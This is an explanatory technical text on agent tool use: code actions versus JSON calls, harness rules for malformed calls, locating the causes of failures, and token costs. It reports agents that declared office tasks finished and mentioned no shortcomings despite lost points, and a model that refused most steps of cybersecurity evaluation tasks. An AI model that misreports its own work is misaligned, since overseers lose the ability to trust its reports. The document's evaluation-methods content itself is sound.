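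Constraining a model's output can do more damage when the model shouldn't call any tool. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) found that restricting output to a list of valid names raised one small model's accuracy in choosing tools from 49.5% to 78.1%. On another test, the same kind of restriction lowered a different model's reliability from 83.6% to 60.9%, probably because it made the model more likely to name a tool even when none was suitable.

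Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, tested this on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Each of 200 requests came in two versions, one with a suitable tool among the ten offered and one without. The constraint limited answers to the ten tool names or "None", so the model could still decline. When the smallest model was tested in English, the constraint raised correct tool choices from 16.5% to 43.0% compared with unconstrained one-line answers, but lowered correct refusals from 59.0% to 35.5%.

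The constraint permitted the correct answer, so this may look inconsistent with the proof. A likely explanation is that an unconstrained model can decline in many ways, such as starting a sentence about why no tool applies. The constraint blocks all of them except "None", and the rescaling can make a tool name the most likely choice. Lee also counted 698 cases in which the constraint turned a wrong answer into a correct refusal, but in 545 of them the model had given no readable answer without it.

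A constraint on the final reply can stop an agent from using its tools. In *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs*, Li, Zhang and Lv (2026) found that several open models in a working product stopped calling tools when the developers required the reply to fit a JSON schema. The software enforced the schema from the first token, so the models couldn't produce the marker that opens a tool call. In the two-orders example, the agent would have to write the final record before looking up any orders, so it would have to invent an order number and an amount, and the output would still be valid. Li, Zhang and Lv solved the problem by applying the schema only to the final reply, after the model had finished using tools.

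Testing tool use and JSON output separately would not have revealed this failure, because the models could do each on its own.

### Fifty records, with JSON calls and with code

A code action is a program written by the model that performs one or more tool operations when it runs. Suppose a shop had fifty orders in October, and its manager wants to know how much it refunded for goods that arrived damaged. The agent has one tool that lists the order numbers for a month and another that returns a single order. With code, it could write:

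```python
total = 0
for order_id in list_order_ids(month="2026-10"):
    order = get_order(order_id)
    if order["return_reason"] == "damaged":
        total += order["refund_cents"]
print(total)
```

| Step | With JSON calls | With a code action |
|---|---|---|
| List the orders | One call; fifty order numbers enter the context | The program makes the call and keeps the list |
| Fetch the records | Fifty calls; fifty records enter the context | The loop makes fifty calls |
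| Filter | The model reads every record and picks out the damaged goods | The `if` line selects them |
| Sum | The model adds the amounts, or copies them into a call to a calculator | The program adds them |
| Answer | The model replies after 3 to 52 rounds | The model reads one number and replies in its second round |

The number of rounds with JSON depends on whether the model requests all fifty records at once. If it does, code saves only one round, and its main advantage is that the model doesn't have to read fifty records or do the arithmetic. Code saves more rounds when each call depends on the last, since a program can pass one result directly to the next call.

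But the model has to write the program before seeing a record. If it writes `order["reason"]` instead of `order["return_reason"]`, the program crashes and the model gets an error message. If the shop's database stores the value as `DAMAGED`, the comparison never succeeds and the program prints 0. With JSON calls, the model would have seen the spelling in the first record.

Intermediate values also stay in the program's memory, where the model doesn't see them. If one order had a refund of 6,410,000 cents because of a typing error, a model reading the records might notice, but a model that sees only the total probably wouldn't. Some harnesses keep variables from one program to the next, so a second program that left out `total = 0` would add its refunds to the old sum.

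Programs that change data can also repeat those changes if they crash and are rerun. Suppose the agent writes a loop that issues fifty refunds, and the program crashes at the thirty-first. The first thirty customers have been refunded, but the model may receive only the error. If it corrects the program and runs it again from the start, those customers get a second refund. Anthropic recommends calling tools from code when they are safe to repeat, which refunds usually are not.

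### What code actions gain in practice

Writing tool calls as code became prominent with CodeAct, a 2024 paper by Wang and colleagues in which agents act by writing Python. According to *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026), CodeAct reported up to 20% higher success on tasks with several tools, with 30% fewer rounds. The models CodeAct tested are now far out of date, and several newer comparisons exist.

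Anthropic reported in November 2025 that calling tools from code cut average token use on complex research tasks by 37%, from 43,588 to 27,297. Accuracy rose from 25.6% to 28.5% on one test and from 46.5% to 51.2% on another. A better-known figure, a reduction from 150,000 to 2,000 tokens, comes from an illustrative case in Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* (2025), where much of the saving comes from loading only the tool definitions that the agent needs. In Anthropic's *Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering* (2026), models wrote code to filter search results before reading them. Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 45.3% to 61.6% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. Anthropic sells all of these features, so independent comparisons are useful.

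Patel and colleagues tested 14 models on 309 BFCL items, once with JSON and once with code. Code matched or beat JSON for 11 of them, though most of the differences were within the margin of error. The average over all 14 was slightly lower with code (77.0%) than with JSON (78.6%) because three older OpenAI models did very badly with code.

Code had a clearer advantage when a request needed many separate calls. With JSON, Claude Sonnet 5 issued every required call for up to 70 items but failed every task with 100, a number it handled with code. GPT-5.6 Sol had no such limit with JSON.

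These tests provide little evidence of how well agents use tool results, because the tools returned only the arguments they were given. In one task, the agent had to use the circumference of a circle as the side of a square. The program called the circle tool, calculated the circumference itself, and passed that to the square tool.

*Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on complete workplace tasks. The models received the same tools either as JSON calls or as functions in a restricted program. A third version replaced the tools with a shell, in which the agent could run any command. The table shows the average score on each of two benchmarks, with the tokens used per task in brackets.

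| Interface | TheAgentCompany, Opus 4.8 | TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.5 | APEX-Agents, Opus 4.8 | APEX-Agents, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON calls | 44.9% (945,000) | 45.3% (465,000) | 41.1% (397,000) | 39.8% (328,000) |
| Restricted program | 52.9% (406,000) | 45.1% (242,000) | 40.1% (337,000) | 37.8% (256,000) |
| Shell | 69.4% (264,000) | 67.1% (377,000) | 48.5% (215,000) | 44.6% (176,000) |

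The first two rows are the fairest comparison of code and JSON, because both use the same tools. Code used fewer tokens in all four cases but improved the score in only one. The shell did much better, but it also let the agent do things the tools didn't allow. Mak and colleagues had to build the 60 tools for TheAgentCompany themselves, and a better set might have narrowed the gap.

Programs also failed more often than single calls. On TheAgentCompany, 65.2% of programs ran successfully, compared with 93.3% of JSON calls. A program typically contained two tool calls, so if each call failed independently at the JSON rate, we'd expect about 87% of programs to succeed. The remaining gap suggests that the agents had trouble with the programming itself. On APEX-Agents, the figures were 86.2% and 90.9%, which leaves no unexplained gap.

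Programs sometimes fail because the agent doesn't know what a tool will return. Rai (2026) tested this in *Beyond Plain MCP* with three open models on 119 tasks in a simulated company. In one version of the code condition, each tool came with a short description of its result, including the field names and types.

| Model | JSON calls | Code, results described | Code, results not described |
|---|---|---|---|
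| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7% | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 86.6% | 89.1% | 66.4% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 36.1% | 55.5% | 16.0% |

With the descriptions, code used 70% to 90% fewer tokens than JSON and succeeded at least as often. Without them, two of the three models did much worse with code than with JSON. Whether code or JSON performs better can therefore depend on a few lines of documentation. Code accounts for only part of the token saving, because the code agents searched for tools while the JSON agents received every definition. Rai also turned off reasoning, which may have made the weaker models depend more on the descriptions.

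Code saves even more when the alternative is operating a program through its screen. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) describes 52 tasks in Excel, Word and PowerPoint. Agents worked either in a browser, where they saw only screenshots and could click and type, or with tools for running code and viewing images. A program then checked the saved files item by item. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 all scored 98% in the browser. With code, the top models scored 2 to 3 points higher at a third to half the cost. An attempt with Terra cost $0.087 instead of $0.17, and one with Opus cost $0.94 instead of $2.90. On a set of longer banking tasks, code tools cut Terra's cost by about 80%.

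The models already scored close to 100%, so the test can't show much about differences in quality. It also compares code with screenshots, so it isn't evidence that code beats JSON calls to well-designed tools. In the browser, agents lost most of those points by misreading the screen, a problem that an agent avoids by opening the file with code. Agents rarely noticed their mistakes. In 349 of the 400 finished attempts that lost points, the agent reported that the work was done and mentioned no shortcoming.

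### What the harness does with a malformed call

A harness can reject a malformed call and mark the task as failed, repair the call and execute it, or return an error so that the model can try again. The same model can get very different scores depending on which rule the harness uses.

Patel and colleagues used the strictest rule. A program with a syntax error scored zero, and the model got no second attempt. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 mini often wrote the characters `\n` where their programs needed a real line break, so any program longer than one line crashed. These models scored 20 to 27 points lower with code than with JSON. A harness that replaced those characters, or showed the model the error, might have removed much of the difference, so the lower scores don't show that the models are bad at planning tool calls in code.

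Repairing malformed calls helps some models more than others, as Prejzner found with two related models, so the harness's rule for handling these calls can change which model ranks first. Suppose model A would complete 95% of five-call tasks if all its calls were readable, but 6% of its calls are malformed. Model B writes every call correctly but completes only 85% of tasks. A completes about $0.95 \times 0.94^5$, or 70%, if the harness rejects malformed calls, which puts it behind B, but 95% if the harness repairs them all.

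Some repairs are safer than others. Adding a missing brace doesn't change the model's values, but converting `"64.10"` to a whole number requires guessing whether the amount is in dollars or cents, and a wrong guess changes the refund. Returning an error leaves that decision to the model, but it takes another round and gives the model information that a stricter harness would withhold. If the malformed call was a program that had already changed data, the error message should also list the operations that succeeded.

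An evaluator should therefore report how the harness treats malformed calls, how many retries it allows, and whether those retries count towards the limit on rounds. Publishing the share of calls that were malformed before any repair, and the score with and without repairs, also helps. *Inference for Reasoning Models* recommends separately measuring valid format, correct calls, and correct decisions not to call a tool. If the harness constrains output, the evaluator should say whether the constraint applies to every round or only to the final reply. For code actions, the log should include each tool call a program made, because otherwise a program that crashed after issuing thirty refunds looks the same as one that crashed before issuing any.

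## How code, state and format errors combine, and how to trace them

Errors in code, state tracking and format often occur in the same run, and one can cause another. The error that appears in the log may therefore not be the original cause of the failure.

### A failed run of the two-orders task

Suppose the agent has identified the customer as `C-31` and writes one program to do the rest of the job. A helper function, `total_cents`, adds up an order's items and shipping.

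```python
orders = list_orders(customer_id="C-31", status="open")
order = max(orders, key=total_cents)
cancel_order(order_id=order["order_id"])
refund_order(order_id=order["order_id"], card_id=order["card_id"],
             amount_cents=f"{total_cents(order) / 100:.2f}")
```

The program picks `W-107`, cancels it, and then sends the refund amount as the text "64.10" instead of the whole number 6410. The shop rejects the refund, and the program stops. The agent reads the error message, corrects the amount in the last line, and reruns the whole program. `W-107` is no longer open, so this time the program finds only `W-104`.

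| Program run | Operation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First | List the open orders | `W-104` and `W-107` |
| First | Cancel `W-107` | Status: cancelled |
| First | Refund "64.10" to `card_2` | Error: the amount must be a whole number |
| Second | List the open orders | `W-104` |
| Second | Cancel `W-104` | Status: cancelled |
| Second | Refund 6345 to `card_1` | Status: refunded |
| None | Reply `{"order_id": "W-104", "refund_cents": 6345, "card_id": "card_1"}` | Valid JSON |

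The customer has lost both orders, and the shop still owes 64.10 dollars for the shelves.

Every call looks acceptable on its own except the rejected refund, which the agent corrected. Anyone who saw only the second list and the instruction to cancel the most expensive open order would also choose `W-104`. The second refund has the right amount and card for that order. The final record fits the required format and accurately describes what the second program did.

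The first error is a format error, the amount given as text. The decisive error is a state-tracking error, because the agent reran the whole program without taking into account that it had already cancelled an order. The visible symptom is the wrong order number in the final record. The agent's code also contributed, since the rerun could not have touched `W-104` if the program had fixed the order number before changing anything. A developer who searches the log for error messages will find only the one about the format.

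Published definitions of a failure's cause give different answers here. *ReCast* (2026) defines the root cause as the earliest step whose correction would turn the failure into a success. That is the first program, since sending 6410 would have finished the job. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the earliest decisive error that remains unrepaired at the end of the run. The agent repaired the amount, so the cause is the second program. The annotators for *AgentRx* (2026) marked every failure in a run before picking the earliest one from which the agent never recovered, a method that records both errors.

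The choice affects what a developer fixes. If the developer corrects only the format, the agent may still cancel the wrong order the next time a refund fails for another reason, such as a timeout.

In longer runs, the first visible sign of failure often comes well after the decisive error. *Failure as a Process* (2026) covers 1,184 failed runs by coding agents. The median step was 7 for the decisive error, about 12 for the point where the run became unrecoverable, and about 16 for the first outward sign of failure.

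### Changing one thing and running again

The most direct way to test a suspected cause is to change it and see whether the outcome changes.

| Change | Likely result in the two-orders run | What that would establish |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the first program with one that sends 6410 | Success | Correcting the amount is enough to prevent this failure |
| Replace the second program with a single refund call | Success | The agent could still have recovered after the rejected refund |
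| Add "`W-107` is cancelled but not refunded" before the second program | Success, if the agent uses the information | The agent lacked this information or overlooked it |
| Let the harness convert "64.10" to 6410 | Success | The failure depended on a strict format |
| In new runs, make a correct refund call time out after the cancellation | Failure, whenever the agent reruns everything | How often the agent mishandles a half-finished job |

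In *CausalFlow*, Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026) automated the replacement of single steps. For each step of a failed run, a language model proposed three small corrections, and the step counted as responsible if any of them led to success. The researchers reported repairs for 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%). But they re-executed the corrected runs only on a programming benchmark, which accounts for 201 of the repairs. The other 354 are much weaker evidence because their outcomes were only predicted.

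Even an executed repair is limited evidence of what caused a failure. The model that writes the correction sees feedback about the failure, so it may add knowledge the agent never had. In *TrajAudit* (2026), annotators wrote corrections without looking at the reference solution, then let the agent continue. *TrajAudit* concludes that success is evidence that the corrected step lies on a causal path to the failure, but doesn't prove that it is the only cause. For example, in the two-orders run, correcting either program would lead to success.

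A corrected run may also succeed by luck. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) therefore starts by having the same model repeat the decision many times from the same history, with no correction, to measure how often the run would have succeeded anyway. A developer can compare that rate with the outcomes of forcing a different action, replacing a tool result, editing the context or switching to another model.

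Redoing an early decision also means redoing all the later ones, so an irrelevant early step can seem to matter. Shah therefore looks for the last step at which redoing the decision still significantly changes the outcome. In the two-orders run, this would be the decision to rerun the program.

This method still has trouble with errors that do harm only in combination. Suppose a run fails only if two steps both go wrong, and each goes wrong 30% of the time when the model decides again. With both original errors in place, failure is certain. With one in place, the chance of failure is 0.3, and with neither it is $0.3^2 = 0.09$. Removing either error while keeping the other lowers the risk by 0.7, and these two effects add up to 1.4, although the total increase in risk is only 0.91. The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result, averages each error's contribution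 over both orders in which it could be added:

$$\phi = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.3 - 0.09) + (1 - 0.3)\big] = 0.455.$$

Each error then gets half of the 0.91. When Shah built an artificial task with this structure, the method estimated shares of 0.44 and 0.45. This test shows that the calculation works when the answer is known, but not how well it works on real agents. The method also needs tools that the evaluator can reset, since nobody can repeatedly cancel and restore a real customer's order.

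### Measuring where a run lost its chance of success

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, measured how an agent's prospects changed over the course of a run. Let $h_t$ be the history after step $t$. They restarted the agent from that point many times and estimated

$$V(h_t) = \Pr(\text{success} \mid h_t, \text{remaining budget}).$$

The loss at step $t$ is then $V(h_{t-1}) - V(h_t)$, and on a failed run the losses add up to the run's initial chance of success.

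Suppose the agent in the two-orders example has a 90% chance of success before the first program. That chance falls to 80% after the rejected refund, because the agent usually sends the refund again, and to zero after the second program. The format error accounts for 10 of the 90 percentage points lost and the rerun for the other 80. This split describes the failure better than assigning all the blame to one of them.

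$V$ shows where a run went worse than usual for this agent, which is not necessarily where the agent made a mistake. If this agent always sent amounts as text, its chance of success would be 80% from the start, and the format error would show no loss, even though it would still be worth fixing.

Shen and colleagues applied the method to bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model as the agent. The agent solved 77 of the 150 tasks in all eight attempts and failed 28 in all eight. Only 21 tasks had outcomes uncertain enough to study. They analysed 47 failed runs, which needed an average of 331 restarts each. In 17 of these runs, a single step accounted for at least half of the lost chance of success, while in the other 30 the chance fell gradually.

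The largest loss typically came 28% of the way through the run, and in 35 of the 47 runs it came at or before the agent's first edit. It usually occurred at an ordinary step, such as reading a file, after which the agent settled on a wrong diagnosis.

That step is often hard to identify exactly. When Shen and colleagues simulated their procedure on the measured curves, it found the right step in 28% of trials and came within three steps in 47%. They could more reliably identify a point of no return, after which the agent's chance of success stayed below 15%. Results were similar with a second, smaller Qwen model, but both agents used the same harness and benchmark.

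### Correcting the state or relaxing the format

A developer can also correct the information in the agent's context and leave its actions alone. *Beyond Skill Evolution (2026)* describes a method that edits the context at one decision and replays the task from there, since a full rerun may turn out differently for unrelated reasons. The aim is to find out whether information was missing, degraded, buried among other text, or mixed with misleading material.

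In the two-orders run, the harness may have returned only the error message from the first program. If adding a list of completed operations prevents the rerun, the developer should change what the harness reports. If the agent already had that list, a more prominent summary might help.

For this test, the summary should contain only facts, such as "`W-107` is cancelled". If the developer adds that `W-107` still needs a refund, a success doesn't show that the agent could have worked out the next step itself. The developer can also test an irrelevant sentence of the same length, as Mehrotra and colleagues did with stored values, to check that the summary's content made the difference.

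Accepting looser formats shows how many failures depend on the format, but it can hide other weaknesses. If the harness converted "64.10" to 6410, the agent would never have a half-finished job to recover from, and the run would pass without testing whether the agent keeps track of its own changes. An evaluator has to interrupt a job on purpose to test that.

### Injecting faults at a known step

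If the evaluator introduces the fault, there is no dispute about where it began. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, did this with 24 tasks from the multi-turn part of BFCL. Each task ran without a fault and with each of four faults:

- A call timed out.
- A tool became unavailable.
- A tool rejected one of its arguments, as if its developer had renamed it.
- A tool returned a wrong value of the right type, with no error message. For example, a number was off by 20% to 60%, or a list was missing an item.

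The first three return explicit errors, while the last fails silently. Each fault occurred once, and later calls worked normally, except that a missing tool stayed unavailable and the agent had to plan around it. Six models attempted every combination twice, and two of them did so again with an extra instruction, making 1,920 trials in total. In 226 trials the fault never occurred, usually because the agent didn't call the affected tool, which left 1,694 to analyse.

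Kraishan gave a judge model the call, its result and the agent's next message, without indicating whether there was a fault. The judge classified whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. Kraishan also compared the final environment state with that of a fault-free run by the same agent model.

| Condition | Agent treated the result as a problem | Same final state as a fault-free run |
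|---|---|---|
| No fault | 26.8% | 63.3% |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Renamed argument | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Wrong value without an error | 58.8% | 60.4% |

Agents reported a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error, compared with 58.8% of trials with a silent failure. They probably detected fewer than 58.8% of the silent failures, because they also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong. If false alarms are equally common in trials with a fault, agents detected about 44% of the silent failures and 88% of the explicit errors.

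Some silent failures may be impossible for the agent to detect. If the order list in the two-orders example gave the price of a shelf as $22.05 instead of $32.05, the agent would cancel the wrong order and have no reason to suspect a mistake. The gap between explicit and silent failures therefore reflects both how much evidence the agent had and how carefully it checked.

Two fault-free runs of the same model on the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. A developer who compares one faulty run with one clean run could easily blame the fault for ordinary variation between runs. Only the missing tool clearly lowered agreement below that baseline. Silent failures had little effect on the final state, but an agent that reads a wrong value may pass it on to the user without changing any data, and end-state grading would miss that.

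Agents reached the fault-free state about 56% of the time whether or not they had noticed the fault, but this comparison mixes different kinds of fault. Within each kind, agents recovered more often when they noticed the fault, though the link was no longer statistically significant after Kraishan accounted for differences between models.

Three of the six models reason before they answer, and Kraishan compared each with a non-reasoning version from the same family. The reasoning models treated results as a problem 9.3 percentage points less often but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Both groups recovered about equally often. An extra instruction to check every result made almost no difference to the two Claude models that received it, which noticed 60.6% of silent failures without it and 59.6% with it.

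Kraishan tested Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3 models, all from 2025 or earlier, so the results may not apply to the strongest current agents. Three pairs are also too few to support general conclusions about reasoning models. In one pair, DeepSeek-R1 sometimes wrote tool calls as ordinary text, which the harness didn't execute.

The sample is also small, with 24 tasks, and the 95% interval for the rate of noticing silent failures runs from 45.7% to 71.2%. All the tasks come from simulated services, and 27% of trials stopped at the limit of 15 tool calls. An agent that noticed a problem but didn't mention it counted as not noticing.

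### Sorting failures by type

Rerunning agents hundreds of times is expensive, so most evaluators look for patterns in finished runs. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) sorts failures on 1,000 short tasks from finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. Of these, 750 require a tool, which returns a value chosen to contradict what a model is likely to remember. The other 250 are controls, where the model has the same tools but should answer without them.

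Soni used four labels for failures in tool use:

- Skipped tool: the model makes no valid call when it needs one.
- Ignored result: it calls the tool but doesn't use the result.
- Invented output: it adds structured information, such as a date or status, that the tool didn't return.
- Needless call: it calls a tool on a control task.

| Model | Used the tool correctly | Skipped tool | Ignored result | Invented output | Needless call on controls |
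|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 86.3% | 11.8% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3% | 15.6% | 4.4% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 79.0% | 18.6% | 2.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.6% | 24.2% | 11.2% | 2.0% | 77.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.3% | 20.6% | 30.4% | 1.6% | 98.4% |

Grok-4.3 had the best score of the 19 models in the main comparison. Most models failed mainly by skipping the tool. The smaller Llama model more often called the tool and then ignored its result. Both Llama models also called tools on most of the control tasks. A developer would need to encourage most models to use tools more, but that would lead the Llama models to make even more needless calls.

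Soni's ToolFailBench counts it as a failure when a model uses its own knowledge instead of a surprising tool result, while Kraishan wants agents to question wrong results. An agent that distrusted every tool might do better on silent failures and worse on ToolFailBench. Evaluators should probably use both kinds of test, since an agent should neither accept everything a tool returns nor reject anything unexpected.

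Each ToolFailBench task has one user message and one chance to call tools, so the benchmark can't detect errors that develop over several rounds. A problem with the harness can also make a model appear to skip tools. Soni left three more models out of the main comparison. One of them, Mistral-7B, made no successful calls, possibly in part because of the software that parses them. Another produced unreadable output because of a formatting mismatch.

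In *VAKRA*, Naik, Murthi and colleagues (2026) check longer runs by executing the agent's tool calls again and testing whether the results contain all the information in the reference. An agent can therefore use a different sequence of calls and still pass. A judge model decides unclear cases. They check the final answer only if the run passes this test, and they attribute each failure to the earliest stage that went wrong.

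They also measured how many of GPT-5.5's runs were still correct after each part of a call. The model had access to the same kind of data through three sets of tools.

| Tools | Right tool | Right argument names | Right argument values | Right final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 116 specialised tools | 92.8% | 92.6% | 81.8% | 70.4% |
| 26 narrower operations | 60.7% | 60.1% | 58.8% | 51.0% |
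| 9 general operations | 86.6% | 83.3% | 64.1% | 50.0% |

GPT-5.5 had nearly the same final score with 26 tools as with 9, but it lost points for different reasons. With 26, it lost 39 points by choosing the wrong tool. With 9, it usually chose the right tool but lost 19 points on argument values. Clearer tool descriptions might help with the first problem, and better argument documentation with the second.

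Replaying calls works well when they only look up data. If they change data, the evaluator has to restore the original state first and repeat them in order. Blaming the earliest faulty stage can also be misleading. In the two-orders run, an evaluator who did this would blame the text amount and miss the rerun.

*LiveMCP-101* (Yin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) covers more kinds of error, with seven types in three categories. Its 101 tasks require several tools, such as web search and file operations. Because live data changes, a reference agent follows a tested plan at the same time as the agent under evaluation. The table illustrates the error types with the two-orders task.

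| Category | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Ignores a requirement | The agent cancels the order but never refunds it |
| Planning | Relies on its own knowledge | It guesses the totals without looking up the orders |
| Planning | Thinks without acting | It keeps planning the refund until it runs out of rounds |
| Planning | Chooses the wrong tool | It searches for the customer again when it should list the orders |
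| Arguments | Syntactic error | It sends the amount as "64.10" |
| Arguments | Semantic error | It refunds the customer's default card |
| Output handling | Misreads a result | It takes the price of one shelf for the order total |

Semantic errors were the most common, with rates of 16% to 25% even among the strongest models of 2025. Syntactic errors were rare in those models but affected about 48% of Llama-3.3-70B's results.

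Neither set of labels has a category for losing track of state. An evaluator using LiveMCP-101's categories would probably classify both the cancellation of `W-104` and refunds to the wrong card as semantic errors. But better argument descriptions wouldn't prevent the cancellation, because the order number was valid and the program had filled it in correctly.

Sometimes the agent hasn't attempted the task. The UK AI Security Institute examined 6,390 transcripts from nine models on 71 cybersecurity tasks. One model produced unusually long transcripts in about 30% of its attempts. In those transcripts, 95% of its messages were refusals, which it typically entered through the tool for submitting answers. Counting these attempts as ordinary failures would have been a poor measure of whether the model could solve the tasks.

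AISI found this by combining manual reading, simple counts of messages and tool calls, and searches by a language model. The searches covered only some of the transcripts, and AISI spot-checked the results. The analysis doesn't show how many more tasks the models would have solved without the refusals and tool-use problems. Measuring that would require new runs.

### How reliably people and models assign causes

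People and model judges agree fairly closely on whether a run went well, but less closely on which step caused a failure. In the table below, κ (kappa) is the measure of agreement that Kovalenko and Redchych used, and α is a similar measure on the same scale. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) covers multi-agent systems, so its annotators also had to identify the agent responsible.

| Source | What the raters judged | Agreement |
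|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | Quality of the result, one judge model and human experts | κ above 0.85 |
| Yin and colleagues | Quality of the trajectory, same raters | κ above 0.78 |
| Soni | Type of failure, two judge models and a rule-based program | κ = 0.69 |
| Kraishan | Whether the agent treated a result as a problem, one person and a judge model | κ = 0.69 |
| *TrajAudit* | Earliest decisive error, two people | κ = 0.78 |
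| *Seeing the Whole Elephant* | Responsible agent, three people | α = 0.72 |
| *Seeing the Whole Elephant* | Decisive step, three people | α = 0.64 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Exact root-cause step, pairs of people | 40.3% |
| Shen and colleagues | Exact first mistake, GPT-5.5 and o3 | 21 of 57 runs |

Zhang and colleagues' runs averaged 156 steps, which may partly explain the low agreement between annotators. In 38.1% of pairs, the two annotators chose steps more than 20 apart. The best automated method matched the final human label in 24.1% of runs, but a perfect score is hardly realistic when annotators disagree this often.

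More specific labels can also lower agreement. Kraishan first tried to distinguish agents that acknowledged a problem from those that noticed it and explained it away, but merged the two labels because agreement was only 0.47. In ToolFailBench, agreement (κ) was 0.78 for skipped tools, 0.53 for ignored results and 0.23 for needless calls. The last figure is low even though the raters gave the same label 95% of the time, because κ can be very low when nearly all cases belong to one category. A program can tell from the log whether the agent called a tool, so there is little reason to use a judge model for that.

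Raters can agree on which step went wrong and still be mistaken. Shen and colleagues had four OpenAI models mark the first mistake in each failed run, then measured the agent's chance of success before and after the marked steps. The chance of success did not fall at 64 of the 95 distinct steps they tested, and only 7 of the judges' 188 answers identified the step with the largest drop. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra chose the same step in 52 of 57 runs, but each also reported a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs. Claude Opus 5.5 and a human annotator each reported a mistake in at most one of those ten. In failed runs, however, the chance of success did not fall at 9 of the 12 steps Claude marked or at 5 of the 10 the human marked.

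Some of these labels may still identify real mistakes that the agent later recovered from or would usually have made anyway. But the labels are a poor guide to when an agent should restart. Shen and colleagues estimated that restarting at the best point on the measured curves would raise the success rate on the affected tasks from 44% to 57%. Restarting wherever a judge saw the first mistake would lower it by 3 to 8 points, partly because the judges would also interrupt runs that were about to succeed.

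## Where an agent's tokens go

Two agents can solve the same task at very different costs. Much of the difference comes from the number of rounds each one takes, because the model processes the whole conversation again in every round. The total number of tokens is a poor guide to cost, since providers charge up to 200 times as much for some tokens as for others.

### Kinds of token

Providers distinguish four kinds of token. The table gives the prices per million tokens that Artificial Analysis' *Prompt Caching* lists for two leading models.

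| Kind of token | Meaning | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | Prompt text that the provider processes but doesn't store | $8.00 | $8.00 |
| Cache write | Prompt text that the provider processes and stores for later rounds | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| Cached input | Stored prompt text that the harness sends again | $0.20 | $0.40 |
| Output | Text that the model generates, including tool calls and reasoning | $40.00 | $40.00 |

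Reasoning tokens are the ones a model generates while working out its answer. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* explains that these tokens are hidden from developers but still take up space in the context window and cost as much as other output. A one-line reply can therefore cost as much as several pages of text.

Usage records are easy to misread because providers count tokens differently. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* describes separate fields for cache writes, cached input and the remaining input, so the length of the prompt is the sum of all three. OpenAI's input total includes cached tokens, and its output total includes reasoning tokens, according to a reply on its developer forum, *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*. Adding up every field in an OpenAI record therefore counts some tokens twice.

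Some logs are also incomplete. *NatureBench* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can match published scientific results, had no reliable output counts for some models, so it estimated them from the log text at four characters per token. This estimate misses any reasoning that the log leaves out, which matters for cost because output tokens are the most expensive kind.

Weinberger and Hozez (2026), in *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction*, calculate a run's cost by multiplying each count by its price:

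$$C = p_{\text{new}}T_{\text{new}} + p_{\text{write}}T_{\text{write}} + p_{\text{read}}T_{\text{read}} + p_{\text{out}}T_{\text{out}}.$$

Suppose one agent uses a million tokens, of which 950,000 are cached input, 40,000 are cache writes and 10,000 are output. At Fable 5.2's prices, the run costs $0.99. Another agent uses 200,000 tokens, but 60,000 are cache writes and 40,000 are output, so its run costs $2.22. Measured by total tokens, the second agent is five times as efficient, even though its run costs more than twice as much.

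Ranking agents by time can give another order. The first agent could be slower if it waits for a long test suite in every round. A developer can also pay for speed. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a fast mode generates text up to 2.5 times as fast and doubles the input and output prices.

Prices also change. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic cut the price of cached input by 75% when it released Fable 5.1 but did not change the base prices. Readers can't update a cost comparison after such a change if they have only dollar figures, so evaluators should also publish the count for each kind of token.

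### How input grows with the number of rounds

Let $B$ be the length of the fixed prompt, which contains the instructions, the tool definitions and the user's request. Suppose each round adds $d$ tokens to the conversation, made up of the model's tool call and the result. The model reads $B$ tokens in round 1, $B + d$ in round 2, and $B + (k-1)d$ in round $k$. Over $n$ rounds, it reads

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n}\big[B + (k-1)d\big] = nB + \frac{d\,n(n-1)}{2}.$$

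With $B = 5{,}000$ and $d = 1{,}000$, an agent reads 290,000 tokens in a run of 20 rounds and 980,000 in a run of 40. Doubling the rounds more than triples the input because the last term grows with the square of $n$.

Caching lowers the price of most input tokens, though the model still reads the same number. In each round after the first, the provider has already stored everything except the latest $d$ tokens. In the 40-round run, the provider stores 44,000 tokens once and charges the lower rate for the other 936,000.

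The saving depends on the start of the prompt staying exactly the same. Anthropic warns that changing a tool definition invalidates the entire cache. Changing an old message invalidates everything after it. By default, stored text also expires five minutes after the start of the last request that used it. If an agent runs a six-minute test suite, the provider has to process and store the whole prompt again.

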